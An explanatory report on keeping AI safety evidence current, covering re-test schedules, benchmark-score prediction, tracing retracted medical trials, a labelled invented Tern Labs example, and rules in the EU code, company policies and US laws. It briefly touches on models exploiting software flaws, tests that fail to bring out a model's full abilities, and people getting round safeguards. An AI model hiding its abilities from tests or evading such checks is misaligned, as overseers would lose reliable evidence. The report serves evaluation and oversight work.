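The problem extends beyond Cochrane and covid-19. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 76 living reviews in which 42% of those with a schedule had gone more than three times their planned interval without an update. None carried a notice of retirement. But the format can work with enough support. The Pan American Health Organization updated its review of covid-19 treatments 48 times, expanding it from 44 studies to 924 trials.

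### What carries over to AI tests

A calendar limit is the easiest of these remedies to copy, and it is a useful backstop for unannounced changes. The covid-19 reviews suggest that the limit should take effect automatically, because teams miss deadlines and readers don't notice. *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews*, a plan for a survey, treats a review as no longer living once three planned intervals have passed without an update. A system card could apply a stricter rule, under which each safety claim has a "last checked" date and an expiry date, and lapses if nobody rechecks it in time.

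Surveillance needs more adaptation. The three sources that Ahmadzai and colleagues used have rough equivalents in new papers and benchmarks, red-teamers' opinions, and incident reports. Under their system, a conclusion still counts as valid if the search finds nothing new and the experts agree, which is reasonable for a drug that hasn't changed. But when a developer releases a new model, nobody outside has tested it yet, so a search will find nothing however dangerous the model is.

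AI evidence therefore needs re-test triggers based on changes to the system as well as on new findings. Each trigger should be an observable event with a named test, a deadline and a rule for what happens in the meantime. "Re-test after significant changes" provides none of these, whether it appears in a law, a company policy or a test plan. A clearer trigger is "Before users get a new tool, run the 120 programs with that tool", which specifies what to test and by when.

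Outsiders can't see every change, and even a developer may not know which ones matter, but both can run a small set of tests repeatedly. In the earlier example, a test of 20 programs had only a 21% chance of detecting that Tern 4's success rate had risen from 15% to 25%. Suppose Tern Labs instead draws 60 programs at random from a large pool and raises the alarm if the model exploits 15 or more. The chance of detecting the same rise is then about 55%. If the success rate hasn't changed, the chance of a false alarm is about 3%.

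If a test with a 3% false-alarm rate is run monthly, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 30% (1 − 0.97¹²). Natarajan and colleagues point out that living reviews have the same problem, because repeated analysis makes it more likely that chance alone will produce a significant result. Statisticians have methods that set a stricter standard for repeated analysis. For a test that takes hours, it is simpler to respond to an alarm by running the full test and to draw no conclusion from the alarm itself.

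Rerunning tests on old models, if the developer has kept them, can also help separate the effects of changes to the model from those of changes to the test conditions. Suppose that in July, Tern Labs prepares to give its users a debugger. With the debugger, the current version exploits 54 of the 120 programs, or 45%, compared with 15% in March. The test machine also has more memory than it did in March, so no runs crash. The engineer reruns the March version under the July conditions, and it exploits 48 programs, or 40%. Of the 30-point rise, 25 points came from the debugger and the extra memory. The other five came from changes to the model or from chance.

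### Predicting scores instead of measuring them

Running every test on every model is expensive, and many benchmarks measure overlapping abilities. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (June 2026), Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked whether a few measured scores could predict the rest. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two numbers per model accounted for most of the variation in scores. The first was roughly general capability, and the second separated types of task, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web search at the other.

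Their program, BenchPress, first stretches the ends of the percentage scale, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. It then predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

average level + aₘ + c_b + (uₘ₁ × v_b₁) + (uₘ₂ × v_b₂)

The value aₘ is how far the model is above or below average, and c_b is the same for the benchmark. The last two terms adjust for the match between the model and the benchmark. For example, a model that is relatively strong at coding gets a higher predicted score on a coding benchmark than its general level would suggest. The program chooses the u and v values that best fit the known scores and converts the result back into a percentage.

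In the most realistic trial, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models, using only models released before each one and a few of its own scores chosen at random.

| Scores measured on the new model | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 |
| 5 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 2.57 |

The last figure looks better than it should because the measured scores count as predictions with zero error. If a model has 25 published scores and ten of them are measured, the median of all 25 errors is only the third smallest of the 15 real prediction errors. The figure for one measured score is barely affected, so measuring more scores helps less than it appears to in the table.

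Predictions this accurate are still useful for everyday work. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, BenchPress ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. A developer comparing twenty trial versions of a model could run five benchmarks on each, then run the full set only on the most promising ones. The method also provides a reliability estimate that users can check to see which predictions to trust least.

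### Why prediction is weakest for a new dangerous ability

BenchPress assumes that abilities will be correlated in a new model as they were in earlier ones, but a new dangerous ability may not follow that pattern. If no earlier model could plan a break-in from start to finish, all the known scores on a test of that ability are close to zero, and the program has no data on which other scores rise with success. It would probably predict a low score for the first model that could plan one.

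Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions were worse for benchmarks with few known scores or no closely related benchmark, and for models unlike any in the data. A new test of a dangerous ability often has few known scores and no close relative, and the first model to pass it may well be unlike earlier ones. Predictions for new models also got worse when the predictor had learned only from the oldest models, so the predictor itself goes stale.

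Zeng and Papailiopoulos report median errors because a few very large errors would dominate an average. But a median hides those large errors, which matter most for safety. Someone who uses the predictions to compare models can tolerate them, but one could be for a model that can do serious harm. Predictions from public benchmark scores also don't show whether a filter holds or what a novice could achieve with the model's help.

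Developers can save work by predicting a model's test results from its other scores and using the predictions to decide which tests to run first. They can use the effort saved to measure dangerous abilities directly, because only a real test can show that a model is far better at something than predicted from its other scores.

### A schedule for three claims

How often a claim needs checking depends on how fast that type of claim can go out of date and on what would happen if the claim were wrong. Tern Labs might write the following schedule for three claims about Tern 4. The intervals are illustrative, since nobody has measured which ones work best for AI.

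| | Tern 4 rarely exploits flaws in small programs | Office workers stop checking Tern 4's answers after a week without errors | Tern 4 is the best model for translating emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | High | Medium | Low |
| Speed of change | Fast | Slow | Fast |
| Short test | 60 programs, every month and before each new version | Once a year, count how often users open the sources behind an answer | None |
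| Trigger for a full test | A new tool, a weaker filter, a newly published method of attack, or 15 successes on the short test | A new way of displaying answers, or a large shift in the yearly count | None |
| Maximum age of the full test | Three months | Two years | Three months |
| If the claim expires | Assume the model can exploit the flaws and keep the extra safeguards | Keep using the finding, with its date | Delete the claim |

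Under this schedule, Tern Labs runs the short test on the version it is about to release on 20 March. The model exploits ten of the 60 programs, so the claim stands. The monthly tests in April and May raise no alarm. By early June the full test from March is three months old, so the engineer repeats it and gets much the same result. In July the plan to add a debugger triggers another full test, and the model exploits 54 of 120 programs. The claim that the model rarely exploits them is now false, and Tern Labs learns this before any customer has the debugger.

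The company can stop running this test after July because the evidence that the model can exploit the flaws is now conclusive. Conclusive evidence is one of the reasons for retiring a living review. The next question is whether the safeguards work. The analyst who writes to the minister in November would find a dated entry instead of the old 15% figure.

The schedule saves money mainly on the other two claims. Repeating a study of office workers after every update would take months, and by then there would be another update. Nobody needs to maintain the translation ranking, because a customer who cares can try two models on a few emails.

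As a rough rule, a re-test is worth running if the chance that the conclusion has changed, multiplied by the loss from acting on the wrong conclusion, is more than the test costs. If the full exploit test costs $3 per program, or $360 in total, and the conclusion changes only once in 38 re-tests, as in the pregnancy reviews, the test is worth running whenever a mistake would cost more than about $14,000. For a study of office workers that cost $50,000, the mistake would have to cost more than $1.9 million. Conclusions about AI probably change more often than that after a new model or tool, which lowers both thresholds, but re-testing the exploit claim would still be far easier to justify than repeating the study.

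## What should happen when a result is corrected or withdrawn?

A re-test can show that a result no longer applies, but some results were wrong from the start. Retraction, the formal withdrawal of a published finding, warns people who look up the original paper. By then the finding may be part of a review, an index or an approval whose readers never see the warning. Medical researchers have traced such errors through hundreds of reviews and guidelines, and found that few of these documents are ever corrected.

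### Following 1,330 retracted trials

In the VITALITY study, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) traced retracted medical trials into the reviews and guidelines that used them. From a database of retractions, they identified 1,330 randomised trials retracted by November 2024. Among the 82,398 citations of these trials, they found 847 systematic reviews that had included a retracted trial's numbers in a meta-analysis. Only 312 of the trials had been used this way, but they affected 4,095 meta-analyses, or about 13 each.

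To find out how much the retracted trials had mattered, the team first repeated each original calculation with all the trials included, so that they would not later mistake a difference in method for an effect of removing trials. Their answer matched the published one to within about 0.01 in 3,902 cases. They then removed the retracted trials and calculated again.

| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses | 95% confidence interval |
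|---|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% | 6.8–10.1% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% | 14.2–17.9% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% | 2.5–5.2% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% | 13.5–17.9% |

Meta-analyses from the same review, or with the same retracted trial, tend to change together, and these percentages allow for that. A simple count gives slightly higher figures. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, quote the percentages next to the total of 4,095 meta-analyses, but the percentages apply to the 3,902 that the team could reproduce.

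A change of direction may not matter much if the effect was close to zero both times, and a small shift can make a result lose statistical significance. Xu and colleagues therefore counted a meta-analysis as substantially affected only if the effect changed direction and its significance either changed too or held both times. They found 218 such meta-analyses in 68 reviews, and 157 guideline documents had used evidence from those reviews.

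The 157 guidelines did not necessarily give bad advice. One of the 68 reviews compared two anti-nausea drugs using 19 trials, only three of which remained after the retractions. With all 19, patients on droperidol had a 36% higher risk of nausea than patients on granisetron. With the remaining three, there was no clear difference. But the guideline that cited the review had not used this result.

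Graña Possamai, Cabanac and colleagues similarly recalculated 166 meta-analyses from 50 reviews in leading medical journals. According to a summary by CRESS, a French research centre, statistical significance changed in 11% of the meta-analyses, and 96% of the new estimates stayed within the original confidence intervals. But the clinical meaning of the findings in the abstract would have changed for 14% of the reviews.

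### Why small meta-analyses suffered most

A bad trial has more influence when there are few others. Suppose the sound trials of a drug find that it raises blood pressure by 1 unit on average, a fraudulent trial finds a drop of 14, and every trial has the same weight. With four sound trials, the overall average is a drop of 2 units ((4 − 14) ÷ 5), so removing the bad trial reverses the conclusion. With 19 sound trials, the overall average is a rise of 0.25 units ((19 − 14) ÷ 20), and removing the bad trial increases it to 1.

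The VITALITY results fit this pattern. The odds of a change in direction were 2.63 times as high for a meta-analysis of ten trials as for one of 20 or more. Results about harms changed direction more often than results about benefits (11.6% compared with 8.0%). Harms are usually rarer, so the estimates are less precise, and fewer trials report harms. In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, journals or authors had retracted every trial.

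Most public evidence about AI models would be just as vulnerable to a withdrawal, because a benchmark result usually comes from only one party, as Reuel and colleagues found. If that party withdraws the result, there is no other party's result to use instead.

### How often reviews get corrected

*The impact of retracted randomised controlled trials on systematic reviews* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2022) examined reviews and guidelines that used any of 98 retracted trials. Of those published before the retraction, 6 of 130 reviews (5%) and 2 of 18 guidelines (11%) had their results corrected. The median delay was 962.5 days, more than two and a half years.

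Another 77 reviews and guidelines used a trial that had already been retracted, without any caution, and none had been corrected. The median time between the retraction and the new publication was 871 days, so most authors had plenty of time to find out. Gavi's *Retracted papers are used in clinical guidelines* gives larger counts, apparently from the final version of the study, and a correction rate of less than one in 20.

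Leading journals do somewhat better. Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, reports that of 61 reviews in such journals that included a retracted study, 11 (18%) were themselves corrected or retracted. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* also found the problem in that field, where systematic reviews had cited about 30% of the retracted papers it examined. Four reviews included the same heavily cited study, which other papers kept citing after its retraction in 2016.

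Kataoka and colleagues did not test whether the reviews' conclusions would have changed, so some of the uncorrected reviews may have needed only a note. But without a note, readers can't tell whether a review's authors have checked their results or have never heard of the retraction.

### Databases and notices

A reviewer can look up a paper in the Retraction Watch Database to see whether it has been retracted. Mo and colleagues say the database contains more than 55,000 retractions, over 10,000 of them from 2023. Crossref, an organisation that registers identifiers for academic papers, acquired the database in 2023. Anyone can download it, so software can check a whole reference list at once.

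Publishers have announced retractions inconsistently, and some have deleted a paper's record instead of updating it. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), from a US standards organisation, recommends that publishers:

- put "RETRACTED:" before the title, with the colon, so that nobody mistakes a paper about retracted teeth for a retracted paper
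- add a watermark and the date of retraction to the PDF
- make the notice free to read, and link the notice and the paper to each other
- send the new status to databases and archives in a form that software can read
- tell the people responsible for work that relies heavily on the paper, such as a meta-analysis, where this is "appropriate and feasible"

The owners of the dependent work then decide what to do. They aren't obliged to act, and the correction rates suggest that many won't. Readers of the paper itself also miss or ignore the warning. Bakker (2025) estimates in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice* that about 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction.

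NISO also recommends giving the reason for a retraction, since the numbers in a retracted paper aren't always wrong. A journal may have published the wrong version, or the authors may have copied text. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* cites studies in which problems with data or methods accounted for 22% to 54% of retractions. In VITALITY, 71% of the trials had a data problem.

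Two other parts of the NISO guidance would be useful for AI. An expression of concern warns readers about a possible, unresolved problem. In a removal, the publisher takes down a text that is dangerous or unlawful to keep online, but preserves its title, authors and date. An AI developer could do the same with a published test log that turned out to contain instructions for making a weapon.

### Judging a result before anyone retracts it

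Retractions take a long time. The median time from publication to retraction was 21 months in VITALITY, and Mo and colleagues give a mean of about 34 months for papers in general. *Beyond retractions*, a commentary on VITALITY, calls retractions "the tip of a much larger iceberg", and many unreliable papers never get a notice.

Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*, present a tool that reviewers can use to judge a randomised trial without waiting for a journal to act. It has 21 checks in four groups:

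| Group | Checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notices after publication | 3 | Do other studies by the same team have retractions? |
| Conduct and openness | 5 | Did the team recruit patients implausibly fast? |
| Text and figures | 2 | Does the paper reuse an image from elsewhere? |
| Results | 11 | Is a reported average mathematically impossible? |

Impossible averages are easy to detect in small studies. If ten patients each give a whole-number score, the average must be a multiple of 0.1, so 3.47 can't be right.

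Two reviewers apply the checks separately, then agree on a rating of no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. They exclude trials with serious concerns from the review, and run the analysis with and without those that raise some concerns. People who tried the tool took a median of 45 minutes per trial. The tool has no fixed pass mark. A bad rating isn't an accusation of fraud, because honest mistakes can leave the same signs. The tool can also miss fraud if the invented data are plausible and the arithmetic is correct.

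Screening of this kind can change a review's conclusion. Mo and colleagues describe a Cochrane review of ivermectin for covid-19 that used a similar tool. The reviewers excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials, and the rest showed no clear reduction in deaths.

INSPECT-SR would suit the novice trial by Hong and colleagues, but most of its checks are about patients and don't apply to a benchmark score. The arithmetic check does apply. With one attempt at each of 120 programs, Tern 4 could score 14.2% (17 successes) or 15.0% (18 successes), but not 14.6%. A reviewer could also check whether the text and the table give the same number of tasks, and whether the testers could have finished so many runs in the time they reported.

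### AI results that developers withdrew or changed

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI attached an explanation to each withdrawn manuscript. It also revised 14 others, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected statements, and one updated a citation.

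OpenAI had all the manuscripts in one public collection, which must have made the two dependent papers easier to find. A mathematician elsewhere who had used the faulty construction would have had to notice the announcement. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the collection, but they came from a single day of checking and don't show how many errors remained.

OpenAI staff left a less useful record when they withdrew a claim about GPT-5. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, an OpenAI vice-president had posted that the model had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had only found existing solutions in the literature. A website had listed the problems as open because its owner didn't know of a solution. OpenAI staff deleted or revised their posts. Deleting a post keeps new readers from seeing the claim, but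 it doesn't alert people who have already repeated the claim, and it leaves no page where they could find the correction.

Testers can also change a published measurement without withdrawing anything. Anthropic did this when it updated its virology test, and anyone who had copied the old scores would have had to notice the change. Epoch AI's "Flawed" label on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI audited, works much like an expression of concern. There seems to be no central database of corrected system cards and benchmark scores, so readers have to search each organisation's pages.

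Many AI papers appear first, or only, on arXiv, a public server that doesn't peer-review papers. When authors withdraw a paper there, arXiv adds a new version marked as withdrawn, with a reason, and keeps the earlier versions available. A withdrawal normally means that the authors no longer stand behind the paper, though arXiv's staff can also withdraw one for breaking the server's rules. Unlike a journal's retraction, a withdrawal doesn't show that an editor has investigated. Nor does it by itself mean that every result is wrong or that anyone acted dishonestly. A paper that nobody has withdrawn may still be wrong. A PDF saved before the withdrawal won't show that the paper was withdrawn.

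### Do AI tools notice retractions?

Language models are poor at recognising retracted papers from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without internet access about 161 high-profile retracted articles. Each model wrongly classed between 82% and 88% of them as not retracted. When shown only titles and abstracts, the models wrongly flagged just 28 of 34,070 other articles as retracted. A warning from such a model is therefore worth checking, but a paper that draws no warning may still have been retracted. A model's training data also can't include retractions made after the data was collected.

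In an earlier test, Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT write 30 evaluations of each of 217 articles that had retractions or published concerns. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. People often ask chatbots for this kind of evaluation, but a direct question about retraction might have worked better.

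Literature search tools can check a paper's status, but some haven't done so. MIT Technology Review tested four of them with questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, and in a later test it cited only five. The improvement came from better data and probably didn't require a better language model. Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, identifies user-uploaded PDFs as another weak point, since a tool that filters its search results may not check them.

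*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI research tools on how they handle retracted papers:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all papers cited as support)

If a tool cites 50 papers to support its claims, and five are retracted papers cited without a warning, it scores 0.9. But retracted papers are rare, so a tool that searches widely may often score about 0.998, by the paper's estimate, even if it never checks for retractions. The score would distinguish tools better on questions where a retracted paper is likely to come up, such as those in the MIT Technology Review test.

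### How to trace a correction

Xu and colleagues could follow each trial because academic papers list their references. A leaderboard entry or a ministerial memo often doesn't, so somebody has to record the links before anything goes wrong. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record what each claim depends on. Every index, claim and approval should list the test runs behind it and the condition they have to meet, such as "below 20%".
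2. When a result changes, mark everything that depends on it as under review, including items that depend on it indirectly.
3. Recompute whatever can be recomputed, and suspend the rest. Each item needs a named person and a deadline.
4. Notify the known users, and publish a dated notice where the old result appeared.
5. Log the outcome for each item, even if nothing changed.

Suppose three items depend on the Tern 4 test of 3 March, in which the model exploited 18 of 120 flaws. An index averages the score with nine others and comes to 61.0. The system card claims that Tern 4 exploits fewer than 20% of the flaws with one attempt each. Tern Labs' release committee approved the model on two conditions, that this claim was true and that the index was below 65.

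On 2 April, an outside reviewer reads the log and asks about the 22 crashed runs, which the scoring script had counted as failures. The engineer reruns those 22 programs with more memory and the same version of the model, and the model exploits 11 of them. The corrected result is 29 of 120, or 24.2%. The table also shows what would happen if she had to withdraw the result, for instance because the instructions had given away the answers.

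| Item | Before | Result corrected | Result withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 15% | 24.2% | No valid result |
| Index | 61.0 | 61.9 | Suspended |
| System-card claim | Below 20% | False, so Tern Labs withdraws it | Unsupported, so Tern Labs suspends it |
| Approval | Both conditions met | One condition fails, so the committee reopens it | Neither condition can be checked, so the committee reopens it |

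The correction changes the index by less than one point. Someone who followed only the index would think it trivial, even though one of the two conditions for approval no longer holds.

If the engineer withdraws the result, the analytics firm can't just drop it from Tern 4's average. The other nine scores add up to 595, so the index would rise to 66.1 and cross the committee's limit even though the model hasn't changed. Without the hacking test, the index would also measure something different. The firm should either suspend Tern 4's index or recalculate every model's index without the test and give it a new version number.

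Tern 4 can stay on the market while the committee reopens its approval. The corrected result makes the model look more dangerous, so the committee could tighten the cyber filter at once and then decide whether that is enough. If the success rate had turned out to be 10%, the approval could have stayed in force during the review. Approvals can also depend on evidence about other models, which matters when one of those models loses its status as a safety reference under the EU's code of practice.

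If every correction suspended an approval, companies would have a reason not to look for errors, and a rival could stop a release by alleging one. Recording the condition a result must meet to support a claim prevents most of this. If the condition is a rate below 20%, an updated citation or a change from 15% to 16% doesn't affect the claim, so someone logs the check and the claim stands. For an unconfirmed allegation, a notice like a journal's expression of concern is enough unless the possible harm is severe.

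A claim should lapse if its owner hasn't reviewed it by the deadline, as with an expiry date. Tern Labs can enforce this for its own system card and approval, but not for other people's copies of the result. It writes to the analytics firm and the volunteer who runs the leaderboard, and publishes a notice for readers it doesn't know about, such as the policy analyst. The firm updates its index on 6 April, but the volunteer never replies. Tern Labs records both outcomes in its log and adds to the notice that the leaderboard still shows 15%.

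## What do company policies and laws require today?

In the invented case, Tern Labs chose to keep a log, recheck its test and publish the correction. Real developers work under their own policies, a European code of practice and a few American laws. Most of these rules require a new assessment when something important changes. They rarely limit how old a test result may be, and only the European code comes close to setting a procedure for correcting a wrong result.

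### When the EU's code requires a new assessment

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. They can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, whose safety rules appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who led the drafting assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

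A company that signs the code must prepare a Model Report before it releases a model and give it to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules. In the report, the company explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The company therefore sets some of its own triggers for re-testing before it knows which ones will be inconvenient.

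Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the explanation. The code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has occurred.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially, or will do so, for instance through further training or more computing time per answer.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into different systems.
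- The model or a similar one was involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments have undermined the validity of the tests, materially improved testing methods, or otherwise suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

The last of these can apply even when the developer hasn't changed the model. In June, for example, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. A safety argument that relied on the old tasks to show such a limit would have needed a new basis. Under a rule like this one, a report that relied on GPT-4 Turbo's early score on memory flaws would also have needed an update once researchers improved the test method with better tools and instructions.

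The deadline depends on the cause. If the company changes the model deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment and update the report before customers get the change. Tern Labs would have had to assess the debugger before adding it. For other causes, such as outsiders discovering an attack method, the company should finish within "a reasonable amount of time".

The company must give the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The update must include a changelog that states how and why the report changed, with a version number and a date. Without the changelog, an official might see 24.2% where the report used to give 15% and not know whether the model had improved or the first test had been wrong.

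Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with three exceptions. They can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The first exception is the weakest because an unchanged model's results can still go out of date, as GPT-4 Turbo's did. Whether the report gets updated then depends on the company noticing that its tests are no longer good enough.

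The six-month rule may rarely matter for the developers that replace their models fastest. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after about ten weeks, before a six-month update would have been due.

The code sets no maximum age for an individual test, and companies may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is "still appropriate". But they must include a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's full capabilities, and people getting round safeguards. This is a sensible way to treat ageing evidence, although each company decides how large its margin should be.

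### Using one model as a safety reference for another

A company can skip some of the work for a new model if it resembles one whose risks are already acceptable. Appendix 2 of the code sets out the conditions, which the company applies to one risk at a time:

1. Choose a safe reference model. The company needs detailed knowledge of it, which the code assumes for the company's own models, and must have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The reference must either have gone through a full assessment, with its report sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025.
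2. Compare the ways in which harm could happen. The new model must not create a materially different one.
3. Run light benchmarks, which are quick tests, of general ability and of the dangerous ability. The new model must not score higher than the reference, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
4. Look for any other known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.
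5. Justify the comparison in the Model Report.

If the new model passes, the company doesn't have to appoint outside evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers free access to the model after release. If it passes for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. The company also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report for similarly safe models.

Suppose Tern Labs releases a smaller model, Tern 4 Mini, and uses Tern 4 as the reference. Mini exploits 12% of the flaws, against Tern 4's 15%, and scores lower on general ability. Tern Labs can then skip the outside evaluation of Mini's hacking skills. The comparison supports the claim that Mini is no more dangerous than Tern 4, but it is not separate evidence that either model is safe. If the engineer later corrects Tern 4's score to 24.2%, Mini will pass the comparison more easily, even though the fault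 in the scoring script probably affected Mini's test too.

If Tern Labs then decides that Tern 4's risks are unacceptable, Tern 4 can no longer serve as a reference. Within six months, Tern Labs must either find another reference model for Mini or complete all the work it skipped. Mini can stay on the market in the meantime, unless another rule requires action sooner. For instance, the company must act if it finds that Mini's own risks are unacceptable. A company that replaces its models quickly could withdraw one like Mini before the skipped work was due.

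The result of a close comparison can also depend on which version of a test the company uses. With Opus 5 as the reference, Mythos 5 would have passed this part of the comparison on the old version of Anthropic's virology test. The new version reversed the two models' order, so the outcome would have depended on whether a gap of 0.04 is negligible. Companies have to allow a wide margin for measurement errors, which should prevent some mistakes of this kind.

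### Records and enforcement in the EU

The Model Report must describe every version of the model on the market and how their safeguards differ. It must also include the model's standing instructions, all relevant test results, and an account of how the company ran and scored each test and elicited the model's capabilities. The company must supply at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. The company must keep detailed test records for at least ten years after release.

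If the AI Office had five random samples from a test with a fault like the one in Tern 4, where 22 of 120 runs crashed, the chance that they included at least one crash would be about 64%. With 20 samples, it would be about 99%.

The public sees much less, because companies publish only summaries, and only when these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. The code also doesn't explicitly require a hash or other identifier that links the tested version to the one customers use, so the confidential reports could have the same gap in the chain of custody as the public record.

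A company that hasn't signed the code must still comply with the AI Act by other means. The European Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is little time to establish what "a reasonable amount of time" means in practice. The code's drafters warned that the AI Office was short of staff and supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

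### From fixed test dates to risk reports

Anthropic's own policy used to set intervals for testing. The first version, from September 2023, required the company to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its most recent tests had been three days late and that some had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. In October 2024, the company extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

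Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months but sets no fixed interval for tests. Each report describes the company's models and safeguards as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication.

Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis between reports when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must do the same within 30 days of judging that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

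The 30-day limit applies to the report's description of the company, not to each test behind it, so a report could meet the limit while citing a test from the previous year. The description also ages between reports. If one report has a coverage date 30 days before publication and the next appears six months later, readers will by then be relying on a description about seven months old, apart from any separate analyses. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarked that even a one-month gap now seemed long, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier.

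Anthropic says it keeps its wording flexible because tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious, its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one, and detailed methods become outdated as research advances. It introduced the coverage date so that staff would not have to rush very recent changes into a report meant to last several months.

These are good reasons not to write a particular benchmark into a policy, but weaker reasons not to set a maximum age for test results. A company could replace its tests whenever it liked and still require a recent result from whichever test it currently used.

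Between the risk reports of February and August 2026, Anthropic also revised its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons once and its threshold for automated research twice. A reader who compares the two reports' verdicts has to check whether the models changed or the thresholds did. Anthropic makes this check possible by listing each revision with its date and a short explanation.

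The largest change was to the consequences of bad results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protections. Anthropic removed that language in Version 3.0 in February 2026, arguing that the world might be less safe if it stopped while less careful companies continued.

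Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that another justification was the bad incentive created by the old rule. If reaching a threshold meant costly safeguards or a pause, the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached one. That incentive matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it increasingly was. In February, Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its research thresholds required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Williams and Freund came to see the new risk reports as valuable, but objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

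### Other companies and American rules

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also moved away from fixed intervals. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled. The April 2025 version applies instead to new systems that substantially advance the frontier and to significant changes in how people can use an existing model. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. Its 2025 framework calls for regular tests with an "alert threshold", a result that signals a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round. The threshold accounts for results going stale between rounds, but it works only if models don't improve faster in that time than the company expected.

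California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report summarises their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial, so outsiders can at least see the rule.

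Developers must also send the state summaries of risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

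New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

US federal measures are mostly voluntary. In January 2026, the standards agency NIST published voluntary draft guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results.

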